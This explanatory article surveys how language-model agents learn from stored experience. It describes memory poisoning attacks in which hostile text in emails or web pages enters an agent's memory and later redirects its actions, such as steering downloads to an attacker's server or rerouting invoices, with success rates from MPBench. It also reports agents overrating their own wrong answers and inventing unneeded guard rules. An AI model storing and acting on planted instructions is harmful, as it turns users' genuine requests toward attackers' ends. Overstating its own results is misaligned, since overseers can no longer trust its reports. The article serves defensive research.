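# Governed experience and update provenance in AI agents that improve by retrieval

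## How agents improve by retrieving past experience

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The program gives the model a prompt (the text that the model reads) containing a task and descriptions of tools, such as a calendar, an email client or a code interpreter. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. In many deployed agents the weights stay fixed after training, so an agent that has trouble with a booking system one day will have the same trouble the next day.

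In retrieval-based improvement, an agent gets better at tasks by storing past experience and retrieving it later, with its model weights unchanged. The agent keeps this experience in an experience store, a persistent collection of records from which it retrieves guidance for new tasks. An experience record describes either a past task, including what the agent did and how it turned out, or a rule or skill derived from such tasks. The technique has reached commercial products. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises its memory.

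Anyone who influences an agent's stored experience influences what the agent does later. An honest mistake can become a rule the agent follows, and an outsider can try to insert a rule of their own. Governed experience is stored experience with enforced rules for adding, using, revising and removing it.

### The learning loop

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the loop in a notation that fits most systems of this kind. Let q be a task and e the agent's execution of it: the reasoning steps, tool calls and outputs. The store is a set of such pairs, M = {(q₁, e₁), …, (qₙ, eₙ)}. When a new task q arrives, the agent

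1. retrieves R(q), the K records in M that seem most relevant to q;
2. acts with R(q) in its prompt, which produces an execution e;
3. judges the result, or receives a judgement from a user or a test;
4. writes a new record, so that M becomes M ∪ {(q, e)}.

The weights stay fixed, so any lasting change in behaviour must come through R(q), and therefore through M. Some systems save every pair, others save only pairs that pass a check, and many also rewrite or delete old records. An update is any addition, revision or deletion in the store that can affect later tasks. The write path is the series of steps that turns content the agent has seen into a stored record.

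*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ERL. In one task, on a simulated phone, the agent had to order a craft kit, move a dinner with colleagues to another date, email the attendees and remove some saved property listings. The agent called the email tool with the attendees' names instead of their addresses, got an error, looked up the addresses and sent the message again. The benchmark marked the task as a failure. The model then reviewed the task, the execution and the verdict, and wrote a lesson consisting of a trigger and an action. The trigger was having to email people when only their names are known. The action was to look up each name in the contacts, check the format of the address and only then call the email tool. In ERL, this lesson replaces e in the stored record.

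On a later task, ERL selects up to 20 lessons and puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text. One lesson came from a rescheduling mistake, in which the agent had created a new calendar event without deleting the old one. ERL retrieved this lesson for a task about replacing wine tastings, and the agent cited the "safe reschedule procedure" in its written reasoning as it deleted each original event.

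The email lesson describes a bad call as the direct cause of the task's failure. But the agent had already recovered from that error, so the call may not be why the benchmark marked the task as failed. Although the lesson's advice is sensible, its diagnosis was the model's guess, and ERL stored it without testing it.

### What a record can hold

Records differ in how closely they follow the original events. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides them into cases, strategies and skills. A case is a nearly unprocessed log of one execution, which the agent can imitate step by step. A strategy is a condensed lesson like the one about email addresses. A skill is something the agent can execute, anything from a few lines of code to a standard procedure for calling an outside service.

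Condensed lessons can come from successes as well as failures. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) use online shopping to illustrate three sources of lessons in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*. If an agent checks the cart, address and payment method before starting the checkout, its run yields a strategy tip. If it finds that the payment method is missing, adds one and retries, the run yields a recovery tip. If it empties a cart item by item when a single command would do, the run yields an efficiency tip even though the agent succeeded.

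Agents tend to follow raw trajectories more closely than condensed lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with stored experience in four systems to see whether behaviour changed. Emptying the raw trajectories, or swapping in irrelevant ones, cut performance sharply on most tasks. Corrupting the condensed lessons, or replacing them with strings of symbols, often made little difference. This was true even in a system that stored only lessons, although removing the lessons altogether lowered its scores. Having some text seems to have helped that system, even though the content mattered little. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has followed what its records advise.

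All three kinds of record differ from stored facts about a user. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, classes knowledge of users and environments as factual memory and the outcomes of past interactions as experiential memory. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that work for outside clients, illustrates the difference. A client's use of Python 3.10 is a fact. The agent has learned a method if repeated trouble with incompatible versions leads it to develop a version-checking procedure that prevents the same errors in new clients' projects. A wrong fact about one client mostly damages work for that client, but a wrong method can damage every task that resembles the one it came from.

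Products do not always keep the two apart. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, lists four kinds of notes that the agent writes for itself: the user's role and preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing project work, and pointers to outside information. The agent stores all four in one folder of text files per project.

### Retrieval ranks relevance

The usual way to find R(q) is similarity search. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns each text into a vector φ, a list of numbers, such that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then scores each record by the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

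sim(q, qᵢ) = φ(q) · φ(qᵢ) / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(qᵢ)‖),

and returns the K records with the highest scores. Some systems add a floor: *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes one that ignores any memory scoring below 0.3.

This version of the formula omits eᵢ, the part of the record that the agent will imitate. Two records for the task "move my dinner to Friday" therefore get identical scores even if one deletes the old event and the other leaves it in place. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) encodes the whole trajectory instead of the task alone, which brings eᵢ into the score, but only as more text to compare for similarity. ERL instructs a second language model to rank lessons by the similarity of the tasks, the diversity of the selection and how informative each lesson is. This method succeeded on 56.1% of tasks, against 53.3% for cosine similarity.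 Its criteria do not include whether a lesson is correct or who wrote it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that retrieved material can be irrelevant, stale or unsafe.

The model cannot easily tell which retrieved records to trust when it reads them. In the design that *Causal Memory Policy* specifies, the model receives only the retrieved texts and the question, so a lesson from a verified success looks the same as a sentence copied from a web page unless the wording reveals the difference. A designer can add a trust term to the retrieval score, as in the system that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines, but that term reflects the channel through which a memory arrived, not whether the memory is true. Because the system adds the terms together, a close enough match can still outweigh low trust.

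### How large the benefit is

ERL has one of the more informative tests. Allard and colleagues used Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 applications and 101 tools. It divides its data into "universes" that have the same applications but different contacts, files and events. The agent, running GPT-5-mini, gathered lessons on 244 tasks in eight universes, then attempted 76 tasks three times each in two universes it had never seen. The baseline was the same agent without lessons.

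| Condition | Execution tasks | Search tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored experience | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| Raw trajectories in the prompt | 41.7% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
| ERL, store complete before testing | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| ERL, lessons gathered while already using the store | 46.5% | 54.8% | 50.7% |

The main gain is 7.8 percentage points, or about four more successes among the 48 execution tasks and two more among the 28 search tasks in each run. Most of the gain came from solving tasks more reliably. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on execution and 10.6 on search, while the share it solved at least once rose less. The API fees for calling the models rose by 40%.

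Only the method in the last row of the table runs the full loop, in which earlier lessons shape the executions that produce later ones. It did better than plain ERL on the tasks where it gathered its lessons but worse on new ones, and kept under a third of the gain. The quality of the judging step also matters. When the agent had to judge its own success, it was right 70% of the time, and the average fell to 51.2%. On a second benchmark, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the gain shrank to 1.3 points.

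Stored experience also helped in other experiments, but the most useful kind varied. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly played 20 text games with invented rules. Kimi K3's mean score was 31.9 when nothing carried over between rounds, 40.1 and 40.4 with two methods of writing condensed lessons, and 48.0 with complete histories. Claude Opus 5 scored 36.6 with nothing carried over, 45.3 and 48.8 with the same two methods, and 48.2 with complete histories. Raw records therefore did about as well as condensed lessons or better, whereas in ERL's test they did worse than no records at all. One likely reason is that half of the games repeat exactly, so an old log fits the new round, while the Gaia2 tests changed all the data. The agents also received their past experience directly in the prompt, without any similarity search, so the scores measure the value of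 the records, not of retrieval.

Studies disagree about how useful failures are as a source of lessons. ERL scored 58.9% with lessons from failed tasks alone and 49.9% with lessons from successes alone. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse across four environments. Lessons from failures helped agents when they retried the same tasks but rarely helped on unseen ones, and successful runs transferred better. Unlike ERL, these agents learned from tasks that the model had failed three times out of three, and they did not see the verdicts. The choice of tasks may explain more of the disagreement than the hidden verdicts, since revealing the verdicts helped only a little.

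A stricter comparison makes the benefit look smaller still. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) tested how much of the gain comes from the experience itself. A larger model wrote notes for a small agent, once after reading the agent's mistakes and once without seeing them, using the same process of trial and selection. On 2,997 isolated customer-service decisions, the agent scored 70.3% with no notes, 76.8% with notes written without seeing its mistakes, and 80.9% with notes based on them. So 6.5 of the 10.6 points gained required no experience. In full conversations, the experience-based notes brought no demonstrated gain (81.6%, against 82.9% without them). Both note-writers already knew the target rules, and the study covers only one small agent, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for stronger ones. Still, it casts doubt on any figure that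 compares an agent with notes only to the same agent without them. These figures include ERL's 7.8-point gain and the roughly sixfold rise in completion rates that Anthropic attributes to tests by Harvey, a customer that uses dreaming for legal work. Anthropic gives no details of the tasks or the starting point for those tests.

Retrieving past experience seems to help agents, but unevenly, with the largest gains when new tasks resemble old ones. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot-controlling agents, reports that a stored library helps most when the model sometimes succeeds without it, but not reliably. It also reports that a wrong belief in the library carries over to later tasks as readily as a useful skill.

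### Stored records compared with weight training

The main alternative to retrieval is to change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does this by continuing the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. It can be the stronger method where good examples exist. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model completed 29.9% of tasks unaided, 83.6% with retrieved trajectories and 94.1% after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A scripted expert produced the trajectories, so the 83.6% result shows how much good records can help but is little evidence of whether an agent could have gathered them.

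Records still have practical advantages. A new record takes effect at the next retrieval, without a training run. Records also work with commercial models whose weights the customer cannot change. People can read them too. Claude Code's notes, for example, are plain text that the user can open, edit or delete. Nobody can remove a learned instruction, such as to email people by name, from a model's weights this way.

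The ease of changing a store also puts its owner at risk. Changing weights requires a training job, but a store can change just because the agent reads some text and saves it. Agents routinely read web pages, messages, documents and tool output, and any of that text can enter e and then M. Claude Code writes notes by default in local sessions and decides what to keep. Dreaming can also update memory automatically, although customers may choose to review the changes first. Attackers exploit this openness through memory poisoning, which means getting harmful content into the store to change the agent's behaviour in later tasks.

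### Whose store it is

Three terms from computer security help describe what can go wrong. A principal is a user, organisation, agent or service on whose behalf a system reads, writes or acts. Integrity means that only authorised principals have changed the store, and only in permitted ways. Confidentiality means that only authorised principals can learn a record's content, whether directly or through the agent's answers.

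An accounting firm's agent that serves two clients from one store of past experience can compromise integrity or confidentiality even without an attacker. The store loses integrity if the agent saves a sentence in an invoice from the first client as a general rule about where to send payments, then applies that rule to the second client's work. The agent breaches confidentiality if it reuses a record that mentions the first client's debts when drafting a letter for the second.

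Integrity in this sense does not guarantee truth. The agent itself wrote the doubtful diagnosis in ERL's email lesson through the proper write path, so the diagnosis would pass any test of who was entitled to write it. Controls on a store therefore have to cover admission, provenance and scope separately. An admission check determines whether a proposed update may influence later tasks. Provenance is the record of an update's source, author, time and evidence. The scope of a record is the set of principals and tasks for which the agent may retrieve it.

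## How stored mistakes change later behaviour

An experience store can make an agent worse even when nobody attacks it. The agent makes an ordinary mistake, saves the run, retrieves it for a similar task and repeats the mistake. Xiong and colleagues measured how closely agents follow retrieved records by comparing each new task with the stored tasks retrieved for it, and the new output with the stored outputs. The more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs tended to be. They call this the experience-following property. It is why good records help, but it also means that an agent will tend to copy bad ones.

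### Saving everything and saving selectively

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records in memory, then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four policies: add nothing, save every run, save the runs a language model approved, or save only the runs that matched the known correct answer. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

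| Storage policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Save everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Language-model filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they saved every run than when they saved no new ones. AgentDriver ended up with almost the same number of records under both filters, yet its success rates differed by 14 points, so the difference must come from which runs it kept rather than how many.

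The language-model filter worked well for EHRAgent, even though it was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For AgentDriver it did worse than the fixed store. The filter's instructions were to check whether a path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions, but the benchmark required the path to lie close to a reference path. A path can easily meet the filter's criteria and still fail the benchmark, which is probably why the filter let in so many records that hurt the agent.

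For the strict filter, Xiong and colleagues simulated a human reviewer by comparing each output with the correct answer. For AgentDriver, they used the same error threshold to decide whether to store a run as they used to score it. A working agent has no answer key, and real reviewers make mistakes, so the strict results show what near-perfect checking could achieve, which is more than most owners of a memory store should expect.

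*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can record an overstated lesson even when its software fix succeeds, and that a failed attempt can contain a useful diagnosis.

The same judges could also delete records. In one version of the experiment, the agent dropped any record that it had retrieved several times with poor results. CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy rose from 63.33% to 67.67% when the strict filter judged those results, but fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when the language model judged them. A poor judge can damage a store both by letting bad records in and by throwing good ones out. Many of the records that the strict filter removed were exceptions to experience-following, because they closely resembled new tasks but the agent's outputs did not resemble theirs.

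### How one error spreads

Suppose AgentDriver swings too wide at a junction.

1. It saves the junction q₁ and the bad path e₁ as a record.
2. At a similar junction q₂, the search returns that record, and the agent plans a similar path e₂.
3. It saves (q₂, e₂) too, so the store now holds two examples of the same mistake.
4. A third junction may resemble q₂ more than q₁, so the error can now reach tasks that the original record would not have matched.

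Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To measure it, they ran a second version of AgentDriver that retrieved the same records, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had planned. The corrected version did better from the start. Its lead grew over time when the agent saved everything or used the language-model filter. With the strict filter the lead shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary agent was slightly ahead.

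The second experiment is better evidence of experience-following than the correlation between similar tasks and similar outputs. Only the stored paths changed in that experiment, so they must have caused the difference. Xiong and colleagues calculated the correlation from running averages, which can rise together simply because the store is growing.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and agents built on it may copy more blindly than newer ones. Xiong and colleagues found the same trends in AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are also old. More recent studies have used newer models to examine how agents judge their own runs and what happens when they turn those runs into rules.

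### When agents mark their own work

Many systems attach a score to each record to show how well the run went. In deployment there is usually no answer key, so the agent or another model has to supply the score. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the method of establishing the true answers varied.

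An inflated score can do harm in two ways. If the system ranks records by score, it retrieves the overrated ones more often. If it ranks them by similarity alone, the score may still appear next to the record in the prompt, and the agent relies more heavily on a record that seems to have worked.

Asadolahi and colleagues describe the resulting feedback with a simple model. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

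e(p) = e₀ + κp,

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean store and κ measures how much wrong records hurt it. Suppose the agent marks a fraction ℓ of its wrong runs and a fraction s of its right runs as correct. The share of newly trusted records that are wrong is then

q(p) = e(p)ℓ / (e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s),

and the store settles where q(p) = p. On a database task, they measured κ at about 0.38.

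For illustration, suppose an agent fails 40% of tasks with a clean store and marks half of its wrong runs and 90% of its right runs as correct. At first, 27% of its trusted records are wrong. These raise its error rate to 50%, which raises the share of wrong records to 36%, which raises the error rate again. The process levels off with 41% of trusted records wrong and an error rate of 56%. With a large enough κ, however, the model predicts that the store will fill up with errors completely.

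The measured damage was milder on the database task, which came from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns questions into database queries. The agent got 52.4% right without memory and 54.0% with a memory it had graded itself. Asadolahi and colleagues then added LUCID, a procedure that looks for records that are probably wrong, without consulting the correct answers, and lowers their scores. This raised accuracy to 56.9%. The self-graded memory therefore still helped, but it added only 1.6 points, compared with 4.5 after LUCID was applied. Some of the extra gain may have come from the agent using records it knew were wrong as examples of what to avoid.

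Using a more capable judge did little to improve the scores for factual answers. In Haiku's store, the correlation between the scores and the truth was 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32, because GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the same answers that Haiku had overrated. Regrading by the small GPT-5.4-nano lowered it to 0.06. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. This kind of checker suits factual questions because their answers can often be looked up. Admission checks also have to handle cases where that isn't possible, such as judging whether an agent handled a customer's complaint well.

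### Rules that come back

The errors described so far are in records of particular runs. An agent that also writes general rules can recreate a faulty rule after it has been removed. Suppose a household robot has a rule that the microwave is usually in a cupboard. It searches the cupboards, finds the microwave on the counter and finishes the job. The log of this successful run includes the pointless search. When the robot later looks for patterns in its successes, it may conclude that searching the cupboards is part of the method and write the rule again.

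An error in a stored rule passes into a run that uses the rule, and from that run into a new rule, so deleting the old rule may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the logs and outcomes but never stores the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar runs and either reads them as they are or first turns them into advice. The advice can be a set of useful actions, an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. The system chooses the option with the best results on similar tasks, after subtracting a small penalty from those that need an extra model call to write advice. It discards the advice after the task.

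Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested the design on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld), with three open-weight models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new ones. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks. Agents that stored only logs succeeded on 53.5%, and adding rules to the logs lowered this to 49.3%. Agents that stored only rules succeeded on 49.0%.

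All four designs beat the same agents with no memory, which averaged about 41%. But the weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, did much worse with ExpeL, an earlier method that draws general insights from past runs. It completed only 7.2% of the household tasks with ExpeL, compared with 29.3% without memory.

Anti-Persistence also selects how to present past experience, so discarding advice can't explain all of its lead over the other designs. In a narrower comparison, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran agents that wrote advice for the current task and then either discarded it or stored it for later.

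| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the advice hurt performance in every case, and far more for the weaker model. Vetting the rules didn't solve the problem. Having GPT-5.5 select which rules to keep raised WebShop success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored rules, but adding the selected rules to Anti-Persistence cut its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

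It is plausible that stored errors lead to new ones, but nobody has yet isolated this effect. None of these results shows it, because old advice could also hurt just by fitting the next task poorly. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for direct evidence by tracing which rules had been in the prompt during the runs that later gave rise to new rules. They flagged a rule as suspect if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by as much as 55 points. This is consistent with errors reproducing, but the same pattern could appear if agents retrieved the same rules for difficult tasks, where they would do worse anyway. They also don't report how many rules were in each group.

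Anti-Persistence wouldn't eliminate the problem, because bad advice affects the run before the agent discards it, and the log of that run stays in the store. The design also prevents the agent from reusing rules known to be reliable.

### Lessons from failures that never happened

An agent can also learn a rule from a failure that did not occur. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that improve the software around an agent by adding guards, which are checks that block certain actions. A model reads past episodes, decides what went wrong and writes something that will affect later ones. Retrieval-based improvement involves a similar step, although this method is not retrieval-based.

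The episodes were short board games in which every move was legal and labelled as legal. The model was told that these were failing games and asked to choose guards that would remove the failures. The right choice was to add none. When the games had no striking features, none of 60 runs added a guard against illegal special moves. When a few games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 runs added that guard. The stated reason was that the repetition probably broke a rule, but the game had no such rule.

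One of the five models, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two never made the mistake. The invention also depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them brought the count to zero. The pattern had to resemble a rule from real board games, since other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, produced no cases in 180 runs. The instructions had to assume there were failures, and the model had to be unsure whether it knew all the rules.

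Repetition weakened that protection. Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran a four-round loop in which the model could propose guards and the system kept any that did not lower the score. The instructions no longer mentioned failures. The unnecessary guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. It did nothing in these games, so it never lowered the score, and the loop had no way to remove it.

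The experiment shows how an unfounded rule gets in, but it doesn't show that the rule does damage. Similar conditions are common in experience stores. Asking a model to explain a failed run presupposes that the run contains an identifiable mistake, and the model rarely has a complete list of the rules. ERL's doubtful lesson about email addresses arose in much the same way, although the failure behind it was real. An unfounded lesson can also have more effect than an idle guard, because the agent reads it on every task that seems to match.

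### When agents ignore their lessons

All of this assumes that agents act on what they retrieve, which Zhao and colleagues give reason to doubt. They found that agents depend on raw logs but often carry on as before when someone corrupts their condensed lessons. They saw the same pattern in GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't confined to old models. It also persisted in larger models when they compared six from the Qwen3 family, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion weights.

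Stored lessons may have little effect for several reasons. Many are too vague to guide a decision. The models also seem to give them little weight. A method that estimates how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output consistently gave lessons low scores, while the log of the current task dominated the later stages of processing. On factual questions, the models often already have the information they need, so neither past logs nor lessons make much difference.

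If agents ignore lessons, the lessons can neither help nor hurt them. Wrong logs would then be the greater danger, because agents do follow logs. This fits the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose stores held complete executions. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, where stored advice lowered Llama-4-Scout's score on household tasks by 28 points.

Retrieved text may do harm even when the agent doesn't follow it. Retrieved items share limited space in the prompt, so a useless rule can crowd out a useful log. It can also distract the agent. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them. In 45% of these failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping sites, the agent pursued a goal suggested by the lesson instead of the user's. In another 32%, it trusted the lesson's assumptions about the page over the page itself.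 In the remaining 23%, it jumped to a conclusion without checking. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, distraction caused 61% to 87% of such failures, depending on the site. So agents that seem unaffected by their lessons on average still fail some tasks because of them.

The kind of error probably matters too. A model may find it easy to disregard garbled or irrelevant lessons, like those Zhao and colleagues used, but harder to disregard a clear, relevant instruction that is wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested such instructions on a small scale. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Both skills in a pair covered the same material, but one contained a correct procedure and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones.

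The content of the skills clearly mattered here, which suggests that agents use condensed guidance when it is specific enough. But agents with incorrect skills completed only about one fewer task out of 30 than agents with no skills, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger loss was the help a correct skill would have given. Many stored mistakes could have the same effect, with the agent doing about as well as it would without a memory while its owner pays for one that isn't helping.

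A wrong lesson can do harm even if it barely changes an agent's average score. For example, it might mislead the agent on only one task in a hundred, but that task could be a bank transfer. Honest mistakes affect such tasks only by chance, whereas an attacker who poisons the store of lessons can target them.

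## How hostile content gets into memory and acts later

An attacker can poison an agent's experience store without breaking into it, by putting misleading text in something the agent will read. If the agent saves that text and retrieves it during a later task, the agent may do what the attacker wants while carrying out a genuine request.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Memory poisoning works only if the agent writes the hostile content to memory, later retrieves it and then uses it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official download site for a software package.

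1. Writing: the agent reads the page and saves the claim as an installation note.
2. Retrieval: in a later session, a user asks the agent to install the package, and the search returns the note.
3. Use: the agent recommends the attacker's server.

Any of the stages can stop the attack. The memory system may drop the claim when it summarises the page, other records may outrank the note, or the model may disregard the note in favour of other information. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore a product:

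P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if written and retrieved).

A high rate at one stage is weak evidence about the rates at the other two. Published success rates also cover different parts of this chain, sometimes under the same name, so it matters what each study counted.

Changes at one stage of an attack can make another stage less likely to succeed. Zang and colleagues ran four published attacks on four memory systems. When they adapted the hostile text to match likely queries more closely, its harmful meaning survived being written to memory in 47.3% of cases, down from 59.4%. The memory systems also rewrote what they stored, which lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version. Summarising therefore gives some accidental protection, but it can also erase signs that a claim came from an outsider.

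The earliest attacks required a good deal of access. AgentPoison (2024) placed harmful records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base and used trigger phrases to make the agent retrieve them. MINJA (2025) used only ordinary queries, which led the agent to write the harmful records itself. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object that an outsider would rarely have either kind of access. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches a personal assistant through incoming messages such as email. They report that, on average across five agents, about 98% of their hostile messages entered memory and about 60% later activated.

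Zang and colleagues got much lower figures when they adapted GhostWriter to their own tests. The harmful content survived being written to memory in 41.8% of cases and changed the agent's behaviour in 32.0%. They had filled each store with 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the test questions, so the poisoned record had to compete with those answers. They were also comparing GhostWriter with a new attack of their own, so they had little reason to optimise it. Neither pair of figures reliably estimates the risk to a particular product, but the gap between them shows how much the attack's success depends on what else is in the store.

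### How the delay changes the attack

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the model follows them. An ordinary injection acts while the text is in the prompt, and its influence ends with the session. Memory poisoning often starts the same way, but the agent carries the content into later sessions.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that misrepresents how a user wants invoices handled. An agent without memory might send one invoice to the wrong address, but an agent that saves the false preference might send every future invoice there, long after the email has left the prompt.

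The delay also makes the attack harder to detect. When the agent does something harmful, it is handling a genuine request from the user and may have read nothing suspicious during the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, point out that a defence that checks only the text arriving during the current request may miss the attack. Investigators have a similar problem, because the log of the harmful session doesn't contain the original source of the hostile content. Microsoft, in an account of how it protects AI memory, adds that memory systems often make changes in the background, when no user is there to approve them.

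An injection that fails at first can still enter an agent's memory. The agent may ignore the hostile instruction, finish the user's task correctly and then save the instruction in its notes. Anyone who judged the agent by that session alone would conclude that it had resisted the attack.

### Four routes into the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. It distinguishes them by what starts the write and what determines the stored content.

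The simplest is an explicit instruction. A document tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as dictated.

Many agents also have a system prompt that tells them to save useful or relevant information, and they apply this storage policy to whatever they read. An attacker can exploit the policy without giving the agent an order. For example, the agent can store a false statement about a company's login procedure because it looks worth remembering.

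Compaction is a third channel. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems summarise a long session when it nears that limit or ends, and store the summary. If the session includes a hostile document, the summary may repeat the document's claims alongside the user's statements.

Finally, an agent may save the steps of a finished task as a skill, a procedure it judges would be useful again. If an attacker has influenced one of those steps, the harmful step becomes part of the skill.

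Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses, some in the models and others in the prompts and software around them. A language model receives the user's request, tool output and old memories as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from data or identify who wrote each part. Storage policies are often vague, and the prompts that control compaction rarely include instructions to treat untrusted sources differently. Outside material also counts towards the length limit, so an outsider has some influence over when compaction happens.

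Most systems then store whatever the model decides to save without further checks. This matters most for skills, because a skill directs the agent's actions, while a stored fact only informs them. Some agents also revise their skills after use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step that causes no visible error can therefore become more established with each use, and later revisions may depend on it. The unnecessary guard in the board-game experiment survived for a similar reason.

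### MPBench: two agents and two success rates

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure how often such attacks work. Its 3,240 attack cases cover six types of hostile text and seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running code. The attacker can't read or edit the store, pose as the user or see how the agent reasons. In each case, the agent carries out a normal task with hostile text somewhere in the material. The tester then inspects the store, opens a new session and makes a related request.

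MPBench reports two rates:

- The attack success rate is the share of all cases in which the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in the store.
- The retrieval success rate is the share of those successful writes that influenced the agent's response or actions in the later session.

Averaged over the two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, the attack success rate was 50.46% and the retrieval success rate was 41.05%. The retrieval success rate covers use as well as retrieval, but it only includes cases where the write succeeded, so it does not mean that 41% of all attacks changed behaviour.

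| Type of hostile text | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, then acted on | HERMES, stored | HERMES, then acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim, stored by compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
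| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and about 43% of attacks on HERMES succeeded from start to finish. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each type of text, then averaging the results.

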